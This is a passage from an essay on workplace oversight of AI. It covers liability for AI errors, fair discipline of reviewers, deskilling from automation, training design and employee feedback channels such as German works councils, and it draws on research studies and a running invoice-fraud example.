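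The penalty is only $500 per violation, though a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. Lawmakers narrowed the bill as it progressed. Earlier drafts covered "workers" and the "deactivation" of their accounts, as happened to Uber's drivers, and several let workers sue for damages themselves. The final version covers employees and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

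### How liability changes checking

Rules about who pays for harm from AI also affect how carefully people check its output. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) uses an economic model to compare a rule that makes the operator who uses an AI system pay for the harm it leads to with one that makes the developer pay.

In the model, the operator asks the AI whether to go ahead with a project, such as a building design, that would earn money but might hurt other people. The AI's information is sound with probability p. Otherwise, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay to check a recommendation, which exposes some of the unsound ones. The developer can pay to raise p, but the operator can't see whether she has.

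De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with numbers. A project earns the operator 4, but 30 percent of projects would do 20 worth of damage to others and cost the operator 4 in lost reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80 percent of unsound recommendations. Here are the results that follow from those numbers for two starting values of p:

| Starting p | Who is liable | p after the developer's investment | Does the operator check? | Harmful projects per 1,000 considered | Net gain per project considered |
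|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Operator | 0.60 | Yes | 12 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | Developer | 0.72 | No | 42 | 1.38 |
| 0.8 | Operator | 0.80 | Yes | 6 | 2.04 |
| 0.8 | Developer | 0.89 | No | 16 | 2.19 |

Moving liability to the developer stops the operator from checking favourable recommendations. When p is 0.6 and the operator is liable, he gains 1.43 on average if he checks and 1.04 if he doesn't. If the developer is liable, he gains 1.67 if he checks and 2.24 if he doesn't, because someone else pays for the damage. But only a liable developer has a reason to improve the AI. In this example, the two rules do equally well when p starts at about 0.65. The operator's checks are worth more than the developer's improvements below that point and less above it.

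Lawmakers might therefore want to move liability towards developers as AI improves. But when p starts at 0.8, developer liability results in nearly three times as many harmful projects, as the fifth column shows, even though its net gain is higher. The net gain is higher because checking costs money and leads the operator to drop some good projects. The comparison assumes that compensation makes up for the harm, which is plausible for a lost payment but much less so for a collapsed building.

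Even when the developer is liable, operators may still check an AI system's work if a failure would badly damage their own reputation, and they may sometimes check more than is worthwhile. This probably applies to lawyers. If operators could see how accurate a system was, they would pay more for a better one, so operator liability would encourage both checking and investment. Independent accuracy tests could therefore partly replace a liability rule.

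De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the operator is liable unless he has checked. This encourages checking, but on low-risk projects an operator who would go ahead anyway may check only to pass the liability to the developer. He is more likely to do this if he is bad at finding errors, because the check protects him when it finds nothing. A law that excuses an employer for having "a human reviewer" could reward empty reviews in the same way, unless the protection also depends on what the reviewer was able to find.

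The model is purely theoretical and treats the operator as one person. But at the invoice desk, the company bears the loss while the manager does the checking. Making the company liable will lead her to check more carefully only if the company gives her the time, information and reason to do so.

### When discipline is fair

An employer that has paid for an AI error may want to discipline whoever let it through. Canadian HR Reporter's *'It was the AI, not me'* (2026) cites an IBM survey of 8,800 employees, in which 43 percent said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer, points out in the same article that being blamed is not the same as being unfairly disciplined.

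Lapointe would treat AI like any other work tool. Discipline is appropriate if an employee knew the policy and ignored it, or sent a client an AI system's output without reviewing it. Lapointe distinguishes this from the case of an employee who followed the policy, used her judgement, checked the information and still made a mistake. The employer should investigate and hear the employee's side before deciding, and shouldn't punish particular mistakes automatically.

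This is sound, but it concentrates on what the employee did. A fair employer also has to ask whether it approved the tool, trained her, and gave her time to check and a way to detect the error. The answers differ sharply between the junior associate at Pinsent Masons and the invoice manager.

| | Junior associate | Invoice manager |
|---|---|---|
| Tool approved? | Yes, the firm was piloting it | Yes, the company installed it |
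| Training given? | Written policy warned that AI can invent things | Not on changed bank details |
| Time allowed? | Ten days between the court's question and the letter | 45 seconds per draft |
| Error detectable? | Yes, within minutes on a public website | No, the screen left out the account number |

On these facts, disciplining the associate could be fair, although Mullen had no statement from the associate and made no final findings. But the two supervisors could also have found the error in minutes, so it would be hard to justify punishing only the most junior of the three. Separately, if anyone at the firm knew that the explanation in the misleading second letter was untrue, it would be no defence that AI drafted it.

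Disciplining the invoice manager would be unfair and useless. She couldn't have caught the error, so a warning on her file wouldn't help her or her successor catch the next one. If the company dismissed her and she took it to a British employment tribunal, it would have to show that dismissal was a reasonable response to what she did. That would be difficult once the tribunal had seen the screen.

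The harder cases fall between these two. Suppose a clerk pastes invoices into a chatbot that the company hasn't approved, because she can't otherwise meet her targets. She has broken a rule, and some discipline may be fair if she exposed suppliers' data, even if the chatbot made no mistakes. But if her supervisor knew and praised her speed, the company had in effect approved the chatbot, and the supervisor should share responsibility.

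Training is probably the easiest of the four conditions for an employer to claim and the hardest to prove. A new clerk may have watched a video about AI errors and signed a form saying she understood it. But if she has never entered a supplier's details herself, she may not know that a supplier suddenly changing banks is a warning sign, and the company can't fairly punish her for missing a sign it never taught her to recognize.

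## Retraining and the loss of skill

The clerk who joined the invoice desk after the agent arrived has passed the company's AI course. She can correct a misread total, send a draft back and ask the agent which order it matched to an invoice, but she still wouldn't recognise a sudden change of bank as a warning sign. She would seem, from her training record alone, to meet the common argument's sixth premise, which is that the reviewer stays competent.

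### What "AI training" can mean

A company that offers AI training may be trying to teach any of these abilities:

- Operating the tool: giving the agent an instruction, correcting a field, returning a draft.
- Checking its output: telling a good draft from a bad one, and knowing where the agent tends to go wrong.
- Doing the work without it: matching an invoice to an order by hand, on a day when the agent is down or its draft is useless.

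The clerk can do little besides operate the tool, while her older colleague can match invoices by hand but may not know how to return a draft. Neither would benefit much from the other's training course.

It is less obvious how much checking work depends on being able to do it. Anyone who can read can compare two account numbers side by side, so a better screen layout can partly replace skill. People need more knowledge to catch less familiar errors. In the study by Ma and colleagues, only people with data-science expertise noticed that their own model was circular.

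### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people who supervise machines may lose the skills they need. She was writing about industrial plants, and her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers automate the work they know how to automate. They leave the operator to watch the machine and to take over when it can't cope.
2. The machine usually can't cope because something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than ordinary running would require.
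3. Skill depends on practice. People get clumsy at tasks they seldom do, and they are slow to recall knowledge they seldom use.
4. The machine now does the ordinary work that used to provide the practice.
5. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases with the least practice, and a more reliable machine gives her even less.

Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated plants need more training, and that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in it. She also saw that companies might not notice this need, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still have their old skills, which their successors will lack. A company can therefore cut training, see no harm for years, and conclude that the cut was justified.

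A plant operator may have only minutes to act, while a company can hold an invoice payment for a day and find someone who understands it. But trouble at a plant usually sets off an alarm, and a false invoice looks like all the others. The manager doesn't know when a false one will arrive, so she needs her skill every day.

### Doctors who work with and without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the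 three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, the rate on days without AI was 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI it was 25.3 percent, which was no improvement on the rate before the software arrived.

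The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could mean that those centres' earlier results were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Britain's Science Media Centre that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

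I doubt that doctors with decades of experience forgot in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, extra practice may not help much. These doctors were still doing 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI, far more unaided work than most companies would offer, but their detection rate fell.

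A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
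|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group was clearly better or worse than before. The lasting improvement suggested by the 36.3 percent figure almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. Because the order of the phases was fixed, ordinary experience gained during the study could have hidden a loss of skill.

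The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, AI cut the odds of finding an adenoma by an estimated 31 percent (plausible range 11 to 47 percent). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the range runs from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. A modest loss would fit both results, though the studies counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues also tested doctors after the AI had gone for good, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days, so the effect may wear off once the AI is permanently removed. A company whose agent breaks down for a day is in a similar position to the Polish doctors, because its staff expect the agent back.

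Some specialists notice the change themselves. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with 42 staff who used an AI system to plan radiation treatment for cancer. Planning became 15 percent faster, but after a few months one specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. These accounts come from interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions, so they are better evidence of how the clinicians felt about their skills than of what they could still do.

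### Developers learning something new

The clerk at the invoice desk never had the skill, so she hasn't lost it. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) tested that situation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with 52 software developers. All of them knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

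The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17 percent. They weren't significantly faster, mainly because some of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. They did all finish the second task, while four people without AI ran out of time. The score gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison, but they offer the plausible explanation that people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

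The researchers also watched recordings of how people in the AI group worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
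| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own methods, so the higher scorers may just have been more curious. But those who asked only about concepts scored far higher than those who delegated everything, and took about two and a half minutes longer.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI did better on the programming task than those without it (0.89 against 0.69) but remembered less of what they had submitted. The gap in recall was the same size 48 hours later (0.39 with AI against 0.52 without), so the students with AI had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

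### What call-centre staff gained

AI can also help new staff become productive sooner. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The study first circulated in 2023, so the assistant was an early one. Productivity rose by about 15 percent on average. Most of the gain went to novices, and Quartz reported that experienced staff gained much less. According to AI Native Landscape, a website that summarises AI research, workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

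The assistant seems to have passed on the habits of the best agents, because newer staff began to communicate more like them.

Doing better with AI is weak evidence of learning. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem, with or without an AI assistant, and then a follow-up without one. The assistant helped everybody, and it helped less educated people most. In the follow-up, people's underlying skills still affected how well they did. Shen and Tamkin cite an earlier experiment in which AI, which the researchers called an "exoskeleton", let consultants do technical work that they couldn't do once it was gone.

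### What separates learning from dependence

Schools have run into the same problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Compared with other students, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better on math practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. A version designed to support students' own work largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

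Other experiments have had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that AI can raise people's performance on a task while leaving what they can do without it flat or reduced, and that the outcome depends heavily on the design of the interaction. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. (They may have been weaker at puzzles to start with.)

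I think people learn from AI when they still have to attempt the difficult step, find out whether they were right, and soon do it again. Call-centre staff probably did all of this, since they had to decide whether a suggested reply suited the customer, saw the customer's reaction, and soon had another chat. A clerk who signs an AI draft doesn't attempt the difficult step herself, and if she is wrong she may not hear about it for a month.

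*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that someone who uses AI to replace practice and someone who uses it to add to practice can submit the same work. Telling them apart requires testing them without AI.

### Whether AI courses work

*Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports a New York Fed survey which found that many workers consider AI training important and many employers don't provide it. Such training could aim to make staff faster, better at finding errors, or better at judging when to rely on AI, but success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others.

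*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) was a trial in which people learned about AI by playing the part of a language model. Afterwards, they rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4). Their trust in AI fell only slightly more than the control group's. The trial didn't test whether they could find errors, and people can trust AI less without getting better at judging when to rely on it. An employer that bought a course like this to meet Europe's AI-literacy rules might end up with staff who feel well informed but still sign false invoices.

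*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes a design that companies could copy to study productivity. It tests people on a work-related task, randomly assigns them to a few days of self-study with either a language model or traditional materials, and tests them again. The design compares ways of studying a subject, so it can't show whether a course in using AI would help.

In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed AI advice lowered doctors' scores even though all of them had received AI training. The trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without the training. In a later trial, on-screen confidence ratings did help trained doctors, so companies should probably improve what the screen shows before they pay for a longer course.

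*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* treats checking as a separate skill and proposes testing it more directly, by giving people new AI outputs some time after the training or assistance ends and asking them which are wrong. The paper argues that existing experiments on learning with AI can't replace this test, because someone can become better at a task without becoming better at judging an AI's attempt at it.

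### Where future reviewers come from

Most people who are good at checking invoices learned to do it by processing thousands of them, usually in their first job. Companies are also most eager to hand this work to AI. For *Addressing Deskilling as a Result of Human-AI Augmentation in the Workplace*, Huseynova (2024) interviewed eight experts. Most of them thought that losing skills such as data entry was largely good. One, a strategist at a Canadian bank, sorted tasks by time and effort and suggested automating those that take a lot of time but little effort. Another would let AI "handle the easy cases" and leave the hard ones to people.

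This advice is sensible for someone who already knows the work. A beginner learns what normal looks like from the easy cases, and she needs to know that before she can notice anything odd. The older clerks typed in account numbers themselves, which was easy work, and so learned to notice when one changed.

Suppose the desk has six people who learned to do the work by hand, and one of them leaves each year. If every replacement only reviews drafts, half the desk will lack the old skills after three years and all of it after six. The audits may look fine for most of that time, because the remaining experienced staff handle the unusual cases. This is Bainbridge's delayed effect, and by the time it appears, nobody at the company can teach the work.

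The company could hire experienced people from elsewhere, as long as other companies are still training them, but each company has a reason not to train anyone. A trainee's work used to cover part of the cost of her training, because the company needed someone to process the invoices she practiced on. The agent now processes them for very little, so her practice is purely a cost, and a competitor can hire her away once she is good. I don't know how quickly this will cause a shortage of reviewers, or whether better AI will make them unnecessary first. But a company that plans to rely on human checking in ten years can't assume that somebody else is training the people who will do it.

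### Practice, rotation and apprenticeship

Pilots have to fly without autopilot regularly, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that office staff who work with AI should be formally required to do similar practice. At the invoice desk, the manager might process 20 invoices a week by hand before she sees the agent's drafts, and then compare her work with the agent's.

The Polish doctors' experience suggests that unaided work may not be enough by itself. The manager probably also has to see the results, so that she learns what she missed. Her practice should include old frauds and duplicates, since these are rare among ordinary invoices. The company also has to make sure that she works without AI. In their first pilot study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after a stricter warning.

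Rotation means staff take turns at different work. A clerk might review drafts for five weeks and spend the sixth setting up new suppliers, where she would phone them and learn how a real change of bank details happens. That would probably teach her more about fraud than another week of drafts. She would be slower at unfamiliar work, though, and the company must not let her approve payments to suppliers she has just set up. If too many people share too little manual work, none of them gets enough practice to stay good at it.

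A protected apprenticeship suits people who have never done the work. The new clerk could process invoices by hand for three months, then do each one herself before seeing the agent's draft, and finally start approving drafts. During the first stage, she could still ask an AI system why an order has two delivery dates, as long as it doesn't do the matching. The experiments on learning support this approach over free access to AI, but they lasted minutes or weeks and involved students or developers, so evidence from actual apprenticeships would be much better.

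If she processes 60 invoices a week by hand for 12 weeks, at six minutes each and £30 an hour, the company pays £2,160, plus the time of whoever teaches her. That is worth the money if it raises her chance of stopping one £18,400 fraud, at any time while she works there, by about 12 percentage points. But if one invoice in 400 is bad, she will see only about two bad ones among her 720, so somebody has to add more from the files.

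### Deciding who needs which training

The company can find out what each person can't do instead of sending everyone on the same course. It could split 60 old invoices with known outcomes into two similar sets of 30, each with six bad ones: changed bank details, duplicates and wrong quantities. Each reviewer processes one set by hand and reviews the agent's drafts for the other. The company records the bad invoices each reviewer passes and the good ones she rejects.

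| Without the agent | With the agent's drafts | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the errors | Finds the errors | None, unless she struggles with the software | Teach her to operate the tool if needed |
| Finds the errors | Misses them | She relies on the agent too much, or the screen hides something | Change the screen, the time allowed or the order of work |
| Misses them | Finds the errors | She depends on the agent | Practice without AI, if she may have to work without it |
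| Misses them | Misses them | She doesn't know what a bad invoice looks like | An apprenticeship, or lessons with real cases |

Companies are most likely to waste money in the second row's case, because a course on fraud won't help someone who already recognises it. The test also uses only six bad invoices. A reviewer who normally catches 70 percent of errors will catch all six about one time in eight, so the test can reveal large gaps but shouldn't decide anyone's bonus. The company should repeat it with new invoices a few months after any training, and whenever an update changes the kinds of mistake the agent makes.

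For the people in the invoice example, the results might lead to something like this:

| Person | Operating the tool | Checking its output | Working without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts manager | A short lesson after each update | What the green tick does and doesn't compare | 20 invoices a week, with results |
| Older colleague | The full course | Practice with the agent's typical errors | Nothing new, but time to teach others |
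| New clerk | Already done | After her manual work | Three months of invoices by hand |
| Project lead | Already expert | How to test the agent with false invoices | A few days beside the clerks |
| Finance director | None | How to read an audit, and why an override rate can mislead | None |

The company doesn't have to preserve every skill. If it can pay suppliers two days late when the agent breaks down, nobody needs to be able to process 400 invoices a week by hand. But it still needs several people who can recognize a false invoice, and the older colleague may currently be the only one who could teach them.

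## Employee feedback and trust in the employer

The older colleague at the invoice desk mentioned over lunch that the agent was overwriting suppliers' bank details, but nobody at the table could change its settings or knew who could. The common argument's seventh premise is that what staff learn reaches people who can change the system. If that had been true here, the company probably would not have lost £18,400.

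His problem seems fairly common. Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain in 2025. A third did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*.

### Four kinds of feedback

Employee feedback is any channel through which staff influence how their employer uses AI. Some channels carry much more power than others.

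| Kind of feedback | What staff can do | Who has the last word | At the invoice desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an error | Tell the company that something went wrong | The company, which may do nothing | A clerk reports an overwritten account number |
| Consultation | Comment on a plan before the company decides | The company, after hearing them | The finance director asks the clerks about the agent before buying it |
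| Joint design | Help choose the tasks, the screen and the rules | Usually the company, though staff shape the options | Clerks and the project lead decide together where bank details come from |
| Bargaining with a right to refuse | Withhold agreement until the terms change | Neither side alone | Staff representatives block the agent until the company limits the workload |

A weak feedback channel is enough for some problems. If the agent misreads smudged totals, the company loses money until someone fixes the error, so it has a strong reason to act on a report. It has less reason to act when the manager complains that she gets only 45 seconds per draft, because it already knows she is rushed and saves money by keeping her that way. She may need someone who can bargain over her workload.

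Employees who help design a system can prevent errors that they could otherwise only report later. If the older colleague had been in the room when the project lead chose the source of the bank details, he could have objected before the agent paid anyone. But a company may invite only the staff who already like the idea, and those who help design a system may have no say once it is running.

### Following one report

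Suppose the older colleague had told the IT helpdesk instead of his lunch companions. A technician checks the agent, finds that it takes account numbers from invoices as the project lead instructed, and closes the report as "working as configured". The technician is right about the configuration but doesn't know enough about invoice fraud to see that it is dangerous.

A report that worked might go like this:

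1. The colleague presses a button on the draft itself. The software attaches the invoice, both account numbers and the agent's log, and holds the payment.
2. The report goes to the finance director, who owns the agent. He can see that it concerns money leaving the company, and tells the desk to hold every payment to a changed account.
3. The project lead changes the setting so that the agent takes bank details only from the supplier records. If the vendor has fixed that setting in the product, the finance director has to press the vendor or stop using the agent for this task.
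4. Someone who didn't make the change tests it on old invoices, including known frauds.
5. The project lead tells the colleague what was wrong and what has changed. The rest of the desk hears too, because the manager still thinks the green tick covers account numbers.
6. If nobody has replied within a week, the report goes to the internal auditor.

If the company decides against a change, it should tell the colleague why, so that he can correct a misunderstanding or take the matter further.

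### Tutors who reviewed a learning assistant

Staff can give feedback for months without learning whether it makes a difference. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. A researcher sat in on their weekly meetings for three months, and the team ran two workshops and collected four questionnaires.

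The lecturer wanted to know how good the comments were before letting them affect students, so the team used them to change the assistant only once. In week 9, the team rewrote its standing instructions so that it would explain context more briefly and reveal less in its hints.

At the same time, the researchers improved the tutors' screen so that tutors could filter the conversations, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The tutors particularly liked the filter and the sharing. In the questionnaires, all but one tutor said they felt more competent at the task than before.

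The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. Early on, one had described correcting the assistant as "a dopamine hit", but in the final workshop another asked whether anyone would value the reviews and use them. The researchers conclude that a better screen can't make up for comments that don't lead to changes in the system.

The tutors' feedback was inconsistent because nobody had told them exactly how the assistant should behave, so acting on every comment wouldn't have worked either. They asked for a common standard. Something similar could happen at the invoice desk if one clerk reports the agent for holding invoices that are £5 over the agreed price and another reports it for letting them through. Someone in charge would then have to decide which clerk has found an error.

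Eight tutors on one course are too few to show how often oversight goes this way, and they had the new screen for only about three weeks. The lecturer had a respectable reason for not acting on the comments, but the inaction still discouraged the tutors. An employer that is testing feedback before using it should at least tell its employees.

### Who carries the risk of a wrong answer

Employees also use AI to find out about their own pay and leave, and wrong answers may harm them. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026) studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees as it introduced an AI search tool for such questions. They analysed search records from six countries, surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten, six of whom worked on the project. The company's older search system was still running, so employees could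 compare the two.

In the survey, 16 of the 25 respondents found the new tool very or extremely helpful, while only 8 said the same of the old one. Trust in the new tool was barely higher, at 3.92 out of 5 compared with 3.72 for the old one. Even so, 13 respondents said they never or rarely clicked on the sources that came with an AI answer. One interviewee thought colleagues trusted the tool simply because it was the company's own.

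The company gave employees the tool but little protection. A member of the project team said the team always told users, "You can use AI, but the risk is on you," and then wondered how anyone could persuade people to use it on those terms.

An employee might ask the tool how much parental leave she can take, get an answer based on a policy the company replaced last year, and plan her childcare around it. Clicking on the source would only have shown her the same outdated page. The company wrote that page, left it in the system and chose the tool that read it, so it is hard to see why she should bear the risk. Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that a customer should have checked its chatbot's answer, although an employee's claim would depend on her contract and on employment law.

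Ali and colleagues found that employees sometimes blamed the AI when the fault was in a badly organised or outdated article. The employees' reports might then go to the people who run the AI, who can't correct a leave policy. Ali and colleagues recommend giving every article an owner and reporting bad answers to that owner.

A company also needs to look for the people who send no feedback. Interviewees said that factory and shift workers often had no laptop, or didn't know the company's terms for what they needed, so they asked a manager instead. If the company uses search records to improve the tool, it will mostly improve it for office staff. This evidence is second-hand, because the researchers didn't specifically recruit shop-floor workers.

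### Algorithms that people can adjust

Employers can also give staff influence by letting them change an AI system's output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether this makes people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. In a university laboratory, 288 people predicted how 20 real school students had ranked in a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's, and knew the model was wrong by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

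Only 32 percent of participants chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate as a group, because more of them used the model.

The size of the adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people online, 47 percent chose the model when they couldn't change it, compared with 71 percent when they could adjust the model by 10 percentiles and 68 percent when they could adjust it by only 2.

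*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with a different task, forecasting bicycle rentals. Among participants who had to choose whether to use a model, 51 percent chose it when it was fixed and 74 percent when they could adjust it. Showing some participants charts of how the model worked made little difference, as 64 percent of those who saw the charts chose the model and 60 percent of those who didn't. The study had 280 participants, too few to rule out a small benefit from the charts.

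Adjusting a forecast doesn't necessarily improve it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people in Switzerland the school-test task and a choice between forecasts from an algorithm and equally accurate ones from another person. Being able to adjust the forecasts raised the share of choices that favoured the algorithm by 7 percentage points, from 66 percent. But it made the final predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles against 17.4. Participants adjusted 64 percent of the better forecasts but 60 percent of the worst ones, and they made smaller changes when adjusting the worst ones.

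The two results are compatible. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who rejected the model used their own forecasts, which were worse, so anything that persuaded them to use the model improved accuracy. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the algorithm, so persuading people to use the algorithm didn't improve accuracy, and their adjustments reduced it somewhat.

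An employer could misuse these findings. If people accept an AI system almost as readily with 2 percentiles of control as with 10, a company can make staff happier with the system by giving them very little power over it. The invoice manager might like the agent more if she could correct the department code on each draft, but the agent would still take bank details from the invoice.

### Works councils in Germany

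German employees can have much more power than this. In a workplace with at least five permanent employees, staff can elect a works council, a body that represents them in dealings with the employer. Under the Works Constitution Act, it has several rights that matter for AI:

- The employer must inform the council about planned uses of AI in good time and discuss the effects on people's work.
- When the council has to assess an AI system, the law assumes that it needs an outside expert. The employer pays, although the two sides still have to agree on the details.
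- The council has a say in training if the employer's plans would leave staff without the skills for their changed jobs.
- The employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor how employees behave or perform.

The last of these is the strongest, and employers can't avoid it by promising not to monitor anyone. The Act refers to technology "designed" for monitoring, but the Federal Labour Court has long applied that wording to any technology capable of monitoring. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

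An agent that records how long each clerk spends on a draft would almost certainly count as monitoring, so a council could withhold its agreement until the company promised, for example, not to discipline individual clerks over those times. It couldn't use this right to block the agent for copying account numbers from invoices, because that is a question of accuracy, not monitoring. But the company needs the council's signature, so it will probably listen when the older colleague's warning comes up at the same meeting.

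In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused a works council's request to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through their private accounts. The main reason was that the employer couldn't see what employees did in those accounts and so couldn't use them for monitoring. The council had already made an agreement covering browsers.

As a result, a company that buys a secure AI system with proper logs has to negotiate with the council, while one that lets staff use private accounts may not have to, even though the first arrangement is usually much better for oversight.

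Two rulings on other technology suggest how the courts may treat workplace AI. In July 2024, the Federal Labour Court held that a shop's headset system required co-determination because managers could listen in, even though nobody recorded the conversations. In May 2025, it awarded an employee €200 because his employer had sent Workday, a software company, more of his personal data during a test than a works agreement allowed. The agreement set limits he could enforce, but €200 is unlikely to deter a large employer.

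Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council, although large workplaces are much more likely to have one. Staff without one have to rely on weaker rights, a union or the employer's goodwill.

### Bargaining over AI

Unions can also negotiate a right to refuse. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, went on strike against video-game companies in July 2024, largely over AI. Its members approved a new contract a year later, with about 95 percent in favour. Under the contract, companies need a performer's consent to create a digital replica of their voice or likeness, and must tell the performer how they intend to use it. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, so companies can't use their replicas to produce new material.

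This is a stronger right than an invoice clerk is likely to get. A performer's voice is recognisable and hard to replace, and the union held out for almost a year, whereas a company could probably replace a clerk who approves invoices within a week.

A contract can also make human oversight enforceable. Journalists at the news organisation Politico had an agreement that required 60 days' notice of certain AI tools and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico then published AI-generated live summaries of political events and offered subscribers an AI tool for producing reports. In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the agreement. The journalists could take the matter to someone outside the company, whereas an employee who can only report an unchecked summary depends on her editor to act.

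### What surveys of consultation find

*The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023), by Lane, Williams and Broecke of the OECD, draws on surveys of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Workers who used AI were more likely to say that it had improved their performance and working conditions if their employer consulted staff about new technology.

That doesn't show that consultation caused the improvement. Well-run companies may both consult staff and choose better software. Employers may be more willing to consult staff when they have good news, such as an AI system that removes dull work without cutting jobs. Consulted workers may describe the same conditions more favourably because someone asked for their opinion. Workers who had lost their jobs to AI were no longer there to be surveyed. The survey also dates from early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

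Studies that try harder to isolate cause and effect find smaller effects. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed research on European works councils and worker representation on company boards, and concluded that the effects on workers and firms were mostly zero or small and positive. This suggests that works councils are unlikely to ruin employers or transform working life. The research mostly predates generative AI, so it doesn't show whether consultation helps people catch an AI system's errors.

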